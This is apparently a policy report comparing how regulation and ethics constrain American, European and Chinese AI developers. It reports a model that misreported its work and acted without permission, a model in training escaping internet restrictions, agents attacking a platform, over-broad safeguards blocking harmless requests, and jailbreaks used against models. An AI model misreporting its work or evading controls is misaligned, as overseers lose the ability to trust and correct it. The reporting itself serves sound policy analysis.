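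Political pressure may also restrain the Commission. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, while Meta has refused. If the code were a serious burden, Meta might have gained on the American signatories, but it is still behind them on the main index. This is weak evidence, because Meta must obey the Act anyway and the code is only one way of showing compliance.

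### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model before deploying it, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, reported in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), is 0.02% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

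Developers don't need California's permission to release a model. They design their own risk practices and disclose them, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The paperwork can't cost much by industry standards. Even if a company employed 100 people on it at $500,000 each, the total of $50 million would be 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

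New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly outside audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today. The laws also cover foreign developers with users in these states, but the threshold probably excludes some Chinese developers. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GigaChat 4, pre-training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, though post-training would add to the total.

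OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Anthropic supported all three laws, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Companies rarely support laws they expect to cripple them, although an established firm can benefit from rules that are harder for newcomers to meet. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

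The laws are light partly because the industry defeated a stricter bill. California's governor vetoed that bill, SB 1047, after technology companies objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It originally included outside audits. The low cost of SB 53 is therefore a poor guide to what stricter laws would cost.

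The federal government has mostly tried to reduce these burdens. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his deregulatory policy, but companies must obey those laws until a court rules otherwise (Mondaq, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, 2026). In September 2026 six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The same administration was also responsible for the most disruptive legal order any American developer received in 2026.

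### The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for everyone. It did so after researchers at Amazon used a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, to make Fable 5 find several software vulnerabilities. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to a few trusted security partners. The licence requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

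Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept customers from a capability they could get from a Chinese competitor. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government did not publish its evidence.

Before the order, official opinions had not treated remote access to software as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power to control such access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) therefore calls the order novel, though the firm thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that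 the department often sends companies private letters of this kind, but had never sent one this broad. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. DW reports that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

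The direct effect on the lead was small and brief. The American lead among models on sale fell from 16 points to 12 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the lead in the best existing model didn't change. The ban on foreign staff could have done more damage if it had lasted, since people of Chinese origin alone make up more than a third of America's top AI researchers.

Some burdens continued after the order ended. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised staff and compute for government testing. Also on 26 June, another American developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so a few weeks of restricted release could become normal.

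The episode shows that law can delay an American model, but it is poor support for the claim that law and ethics handicap developers in democracies, because the delay came from a confidential national-security order without the open legal process expected in a democracy. Anthropic said it would accept a government power to block unsafe models if the process were transparent and fair.

### Copyright and privacy

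Copyright could in principle stop development. OpenAI told the British government that training modern AI without copyrighted material would be "impossible" (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). In June 2025, however, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but had no right to keep a library of pirated copies.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement equaled about 12% of the $13 billion it raised from investors that month, and it didn't have to withdraw a model. But American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, which for 500,000 books would be $75 billion. Developers have to take that risk seriously even if such an award is unlikely.

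Disclosure rules may increase the risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the published summaries of training content should help copyright holders exercise their rights, which can include suing. California also requires developers to publish information about their training data.

Privacy law has caused longer delays, mostly for Europeans. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU two months later than in most other countries. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta didn't start until 11 months later. People elsewhere could still use ChatGPT and Bard, so those delays didn't shorten the American lead. Training without some European posts might make a model slightly worse, mainly in European languages.

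### GPT-6.1 Astra and firms' own limits

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests in which the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

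OpenAI probably shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only partly out of conscience. The decision was also ordinary quality control, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI had legal worries too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

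OpenAI had given no exact release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on Artificial Analysis's index by 17 November, so the delay was at most about seven weeks and may have been only two or three. Seven weeks is a fifth to a third of a five-to-eight-month lead. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, so at least some of that time went into improving the product. Customers also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

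The effect on the American lead was smaller still, because that lead depends on whichever American firm is ahead. GPT-6.1 Astra might have taken first place for part of October. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index second to Claude Fable 5.2, so it didn't raise the best American score. OpenAI's delay mainly helped its American competitors, including Anthropic, which launched a new model on the day the news broke.

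A separate pause in September affected research directly. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models until it could add precautions. The pause was still in force when the GPT-6.1 Astra news came out on 28 September. A pause of a few days makes little difference to the Western lead, but one of several months at all the leading firms would reduce it.

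The effects of Anthropic's limits are harder to measure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figures. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Those people could have been doing other research or product work. Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses affects customers and contracts more than research.

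### Studies of regulation and innovation

The most relevant studies concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that new arrivals fell by half. Because the store serves people both inside and outside Europe, they had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes to the store might also explain part of the fall.

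*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. It used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computation relative to the American firms. These reductions were equivalent to an estimated 20% increase in the cost of data.

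The effects also varied with company size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which increased market concentration by 17%.

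These costs are real, but the findings don't apply directly to frontier developers. Apps and advertising depend on personal data, whereas frontier developers mostly pre-train on public web text and spend heavily on chips. If data made up 5% of a developer's costs, a 20% increase in the price of data would raise total costs by only 1%. The studies also measure costs to companies without putting a value on better privacy.

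*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, estimates that French labour rules that apply only to firms with at least 50 employees reduce innovation across the country's economy by about 5.4%. The estimate is based on a sharp drop in the proportion of firms that innovate just below that size, apparently because growing would bring extra obligations.

SB 53 also has a threshold, at $500 million of revenue. A developer that needs billions of dollars for chips is unlikely to limit its sales to avoid publishing a safety plan, but a similar threshold could discourage a small software company from growing if the rules above it were expensive to follow.

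### What Europe's absence from the frontier shows

Critics of regulation often blame Europe's strict digital rules for its lack of a firm near the frontier. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) and puts more blame on weak capital markets, a market split along national lines, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract skilled immigrants. The timing supports her view, since American companies dominated search and social networks well before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

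Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, accepts much of this diagnosis but gives regulation more weight in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. The report counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It also criticises the AI Act for placing extra duties on models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

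Looser rules alone probably wouldn't help with frontier models, though this is the main point of disagreement. Britain, Canada and Japan have no equivalent of the AI Act, and none of them has its own firm near the frontier. The Act also applies to American firms that sell in Europe, so it can't fully explain why they are ahead of Mistral. Money explains more of the difference. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the same month Anthropic raised $13 billion.

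But regulation and investment aren't fully separate causes. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture funding for young European technology firms fell relative to funding for their American counterparts after the GDPR took effect. Dozens of national regulators also help keep the European market divided. Draghi's argument is therefore stronger for small companies that use personal data or sell specialised software than for companies trying to match OpenAI.

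### How constraints could do more harm

Local opposition to data centres could slow American developers more than any AI law, because it limits compute. In a March 2025 report, Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked American projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Some of these developers presumably built elsewhere, so the figures overstate the lost capacity. Even so, residents' power to block construction in a democracy could matter more as the leading firms need more electricity.

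Amodei sees the hostility to data centres mostly as an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, laws about noise or electricity prices may not end it. Nobody has yet estimated how many months of delay the blocked projects cause.

Florida's request for an injunction threatens OpenAI's release schedule more than SB 53's penalties do, because a judge could stop new releases altogether. The Commerce Department's order shows that an official can have a similar effect without a trial. Companies can plan for a yearly audit much more easily than for a sudden order to switch off their best product.

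Defenders of constraints argue that safety also helps companies keep customers and staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors often became interested in the same practice once they heard about it. Anthropic benefits if people believe this, but it also has the highest-scoring model on the main index, so its constraints evidently haven't kept it from leading, though it might be further ahead without them.

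Customers don't always reward caution. Anthropic acknowledges complaints that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and says that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks had commercial costs. Airbnb and DoorDash said they chose Chinese models partly for their price and flexibility. Hospitals and banks may care more about safety, but no source here measures how much extra business safety brings developers.

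The security argument is stronger, because time spent protecting a model's weights from theft can preserve a lead of many months. Poor controls can also cause delays. OpenAI paused training after failing to keep a model offline, and its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in the summer added to the pressure for outside checks. A company that skips precautions may save a few weeks but later lose more time to an investigation or a court order.

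### The leaders' speed and the chance to enter

The measured delays to leading firms mostly last weeks and mostly affect releases. Rules can matter more for new companies, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million legal bill would be 0.1% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending but 10% of a new company's $50 million budget.

The American laws reduce this problem by exempting developers below the compute threshold and placing the heaviest duties on those with large revenues. The EU's basic duties cover more developers, as the requests to more than 30 companies show. A small European developer might have to publish a training summary and defend a copyright claim before it has much revenue. But compliance is more likely to determine how many smaller developers survive, especially in Europe, than who reaches the frontier, which depends mostly on money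 and chips.

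## What the Chinese state's controls cost its own developers

Delays of a few weeks put Western developers at a disadvantage only if their Chinese rivals face shorter delays. Since August 2023, Chinese firms have had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public in China. The state also pressures developers over which chips they buy and where their researchers travel.

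### From finished model to public launch

The basic rules, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 to describe how the process works. A firm with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

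1. It files its algorithm with the CAC, which is mostly a formality.
2. It samples its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the firm can't use that source.
3. It builds banks of test questions and a list of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting banned content, then runs the tests and writes up the results.
4. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with accounts for testing the model. If officials don't like the answers, the firm retrains the model and they try it again.
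5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the firm displays the filing number in its product. It is supposed to update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

The pass marks are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers free of the risks |
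| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |

Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest, such as breaches of copyright or privacy, would be familiar to an EU lawyer. The permitted questions include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 banned questions and at most 15 of 300 permitted ones.

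The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any separate filter is applied. A developer therefore has to train the restrictions into the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights also gets the restrictions.

The standard may be less strict in practice. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the tougher parts when Chinese firms compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax also helped to draft the standard.

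Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang, a law professor, regards it as registration, since many firms only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment regards it as licensing in practice, because officials withhold their acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's view better, at least for public chatbots. No firm formally fails, but some can spend a long time adjusting a model and resubmitting it.

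### Exemptions and waiting times

The rules exempt research, development and internal use, as long as the mainland public can't use the result. They also exempt services sold only abroad. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that sells help with filings, an app built on somebody else's filed model needs only a lighter registration. A firm that changes a model's weights, or runs an open-weight model itself, needs the full filing.

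In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian estimates from more than 6,000 registry records that a newly developed model waits two to five months. Claude Fable 5, by comparison, was off the market for 19 days. But a Chinese firm usually waits only once for each family of models, because the registry lists families and developers rarely refile for a new version. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. Under the standard, developers should run new in-house tests after a major update, which is much quicker than waiting for officials.

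The wait therefore mostly affects newcomers and probably adds little to the lag of established firms such as Moonshot. It also hasn't kept many firms out recently. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 988 by the end of June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) puts the total at 796 at the end of February. The CAC added 72 in March and April, which leaves about 120 for May and June.

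Developers had a harder time in the early months. *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that some companies waited several months for an answer, while others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. Comparisons of today's best models don't measure this loss, because the companies that left generative AI have no models to compare.

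### Censored answers and weaker reasoning

In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding expected censorship to make Chinese chatbots less useful. They argued that developers had only crude ways of steering a model away from a topic, and that the penalties for a mistake would push Chinese firms to block too much. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

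The controls have a large effect on political answers. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compares how Chinese and American models responded to 145 political questions. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused only a few per cent. In a 2025 test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models.

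Neither result is much evidence of how well the models reason. CAISI scored political narratives separately from capability, and DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, which have little to do with party history. A model that refuses a question about Tiananmen may well contain the answer. Retraining it slightly is one way to check. This should recover the answer if the developer only trained the model to withhold it, but won't if the developer removed the facts from the pre-training data.

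In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on those topics and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests. The censorship seems to have been fairly easy to remove and to have left the model's other abilities intact. Perplexity was promoting a product, though, and the experiment can't show what DeepSeek's engineers would have built with the time they spent on compliance.

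Censorship can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive terms, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that political training had caused this by accident, but it couldn't see how DeepSeek had trained the model. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't detect the effect because their tasks don't mention Tibet.

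Stricter limits on training data could do more harm. The previous version of the standard, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its internet laws. A strict reading might have excluded Wikipedia. The current standard's training-data section has no such clause.

### Chips and researchers

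State pressure over chips has probably harmed Chinese developers more than censorship has, because it affects research. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May 2025 mainly because it had tried and failed to train on Huawei's chips at officials' urging. DeepSeek didn't release V4 until April 2026. The officials can't be blamed for all eleven months, since DeepSeek improved V3 in the meantime and models are often late for other reasons.

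Beijing's own policy may also be worsening the chip shortage. President Trump has said that it mostly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. However, Trump had approved those sales and might prefer to blame Beijing if they don't happen.

The choice could still benefit China later. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a trade-off between better models soon and an industry that can withstand sanctions. Chinese chipmakers held 41% of their home market by May 2026, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, though American export controls must account for some of that share.

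The state has also restricted foreign travel by its best researchers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security".

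These limits may keep some people in China who would otherwise have left. They also give talented students a reason to leave before they become important enough for the list, and Chinese researchers in California a reason not to come home. The number of people covered and the effect on hiring are unknown.

The CAC may also soon interfere with distillation. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report that the regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' questions to Claude. If the CAC stopped this practice, it would help Anthropic protect its models.

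### New laws in the autumn of 2026

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), it promised safety standards for a model's whole life, from data and computing power to deployment. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden, the NDRC also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which firms can experiment under lighter supervision.

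That announcement did not itself change the law. The NDRC had already promised faster legislation in July. The State Council, China's cabinet, did the same in May, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 drafts the cabinet planned to submit to the legislature's standing committee. The phrase about a model's whole life matters most because a law that covers development as well as public services could end the exemption for research. That would slow Chinese firms more than anything in the present rules.

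A draft from October could affect them sooner. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of leading models, including their weights. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, the draft covers any model that meets one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level.
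- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a major evaluation, which could be of performance, safety, usage or something else.

The draft rule exempts technology that is already public, which gives firms a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Until then, they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. It isn't clear whether posting weights online counts as an export, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover such releases.

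The draft could reduce the foreign business that firms depend on, though it wouldn't stop anyone from training a better model. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text models earn little inside China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Firms could presumably still sell foreigners access to models on their own servers, but they would lose some of the popularity that free weights have brought them.

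### The Chinese and Western constraints compared

| Constraint | Research | Release | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and safety tests | exempt | two to five months, usually once per firm | tests, filtering, retraining | banned topics |
| Pressure to use Chinese chips | failed training at DeepSeek | one reported delay | extra engineering | no limit |
| Travel limits | less contact with foreign researchers | no known delay | harder recruitment | no limit |
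| Draft export controls | no direct effect | registration now, perhaps licences later | possible loss of foreign sales | fewer open weights abroad |
| Planned AI law | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The biggest difference from the Western list is in research. The known interruptions to American research in 2026 lasted days or weeks, while Chinese developers have faced pressure over chips since at least 2025 and increasingly tight travel limits. These controls have probably delayed China's leading developers more than legal and ethical constraints have delayed America's, but this judgement is based on a handful of reported cases because nobody has measured the total delay on either side.

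American firms spend more effort than Chinese firms on some safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek presumably saved some staff time and compute by doing less, and its customers had fewer harmless requests blocked. This is the best evidence in the Chinese record that safeguards handicap American firms, although it doesn't show that safeguards delay them.

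### Subsidies, data and fast construction

The state also subsidizes developers. Dozens of cities pay them for registering a model, usually between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000), according to Qian. For a small company, the reward might cover the whole cost of compliance. Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) for a foundation model, and several local governments give developers vouchers for computing time.

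Such sums do little for a firm trying to match OpenAI. Hangzhou's reward is 0.14% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The central government offers more, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, but Anthropic raised more than that in a single month in 2025. RAND also found that the state allocated chips to companies inefficiently, which is especially wasteful when chips are scarce.

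DeepSeek may be getting a more valuable kind of support. The state now owns part of it, and Asia Society reports that its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will back it. A firm with that backing can survive years of losses that might put Moonshot out of business, but it will also find it harder to refuse the next time officials recommend a chip.

China's clearest advantage is fast construction. It can build power stations and data centres without the local opposition that has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars of American projects. According to official figures in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1* (Tang, 2026), China's computing power for AI reached 2.8 times the previous year's level by June 2026, and its first 100,000-chip cluster of domestic hardware is in operation. But the world's total tripled in 2025, so China is roughly keeping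 pace. Huawei's newest chip is half as fast as an H100. If the cluster's chips run at that speed, the cluster has about 4% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

State data is less useful than it sounds. The NDRC counts more than 120,000 "high-quality datasets", but the count doesn't show what they contain. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft rules on applying data property rights to AI, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). Clearer rights might persuade companies to sell one another useful data, which Qian says they now have little incentive to do.

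The state is also a customer, but not yet an important one for language models. Qian's registry records include medical assistants at five public hospitals and customer-service bots at seven state-controlled banks. Such narrow uses don't push developers to build frontier models.

### The studies of facial recognition

Government contracts have done far more for facial recognition, another branch of Chinese AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local protests with almost three million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely. To check that unrest caused the purchases, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy.

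They then found that the companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards than they had before, including products for private customers. An earlier study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, helps explain why. It compared contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras to contracts from forces with few. Firms with access to more footage later developed more commercial software, apparently because they could reuse the data or the algorithms they had trained on it.

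These careful studies refute the simple idea that autocracies can't innovate, but there are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to language models. Police footage is exactly the data needed to train a facial-recognition system, but it is of little use for training a language model. Chinese language-model firms also depend increasingly on customers abroad, whereas facial-recognition firms had an ideal customer in the police. And a few good contracts might pay for a facial-recognition product, but not for the chips needed for a frontier model.

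The state also has political reasons to buy facial recognition but to test and restrict chatbots. Facial recognition helps it control people, so it buys more when it feels threatened, while a chatbot that will discuss anything is a potential threat. The studies also compare Chinese firms only with each other, so they can't show that autocracy produces more innovation than democracy would have.

### The 2023 argument, three years later

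Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that regulating American AI would not give China the lead, citing China's own controls and its dependence on foreign research and hardware. Of the Chinese language models they examined, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

China has since come closer than they expected. One reason may be that Beijing softened the rules they worried about. The April 2023 draft covered research as well as products, and would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. The final version exempts research and requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also narrowed the security assessment, which the draft had required of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

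Their main conclusion has held up so far, since China still hasn't taken the lead. Sheehan now makes a similar argument from China's success, writing that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and "largely caught up" during that time. "Largely caught up" overstates how close China is, but the lag did shrink while the rules were in force. Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused the lag to shrink, and gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power.

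China's experience is weaker evidence of how strict rules would affect the leading American developers. A Chinese firm that loses three months to paperwork can make up some of the time by copying the leaders, an option the leaders themselves don't have. American developers have also never worked under rules as demanding as China's. The record since 2023 therefore supports light regulation of the kind California has adopted, but doesn't show how far a much stricter law would set them back.

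## Limits on military use and their effect on the rivalry

Better language models give a country a military advantage only if its armed forces use them. In 2026 the Pentagon began removing the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, because the company wouldn't allow two military uses. *Red Lines*, a CNAS study (Remler, 2026), says that no Chinese company has the legal or political room to refuse the Communist Party. The claim that ethics handicaps democracies therefore looks stronger for military use than for research or product releases.

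### What armed forces do with language models

Most known military uses of language models are desk work. Intelligence analysts have more messages, images and reports than they can get through, and a model can translate, summarise and compare them. Planners use models to draft options and track supplies, programmers use them to write software, and hackers use them to look for weaknesses in computer systems. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

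Models can also help choose targets and assess the damage after a strike. The US military reportedly used Claude for some of this targeting in Iran in 2026, where American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how many targets Claude suggested, or how many the forces would have hit without it. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

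Large models are much less suitable for running inside weapons. They need too much power for a small drone, and a fast weapon can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, especially if the enemy is jamming its signals. Developers can shrink a model by distillation or by storing its weights less precisely. Remler thinks small versions of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models could plausibly run on the hardware that armed forces use at the operational level, above individual weapons.

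### When an older model is good enough

For much of this desk work, a model from several months ago may be enough. Remler compares early 2026 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 56.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 54% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 65%. Remler judges the Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. That judgement involves some guesswork, because the test measures software skills.

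Delays in approving a model can also matter more than the lag between countries. If, hypothetically, American forces took nine months to approve a new model and Chinese forces took three, a six-month American lead would disappear. Military approval can be slow. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received clearance for top-secret work, more than twice the five-to-eight-month Chinese lag. The vetting covered the company, so approving each later model should be quicker.

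A lead of a few months matters more in hacking, where a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in this field. Their main example is the September warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was five months old by then, so the example shows a lag only slightly shorter than six months.

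### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms already allowed military users to do things ordinary customers couldn't, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

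In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

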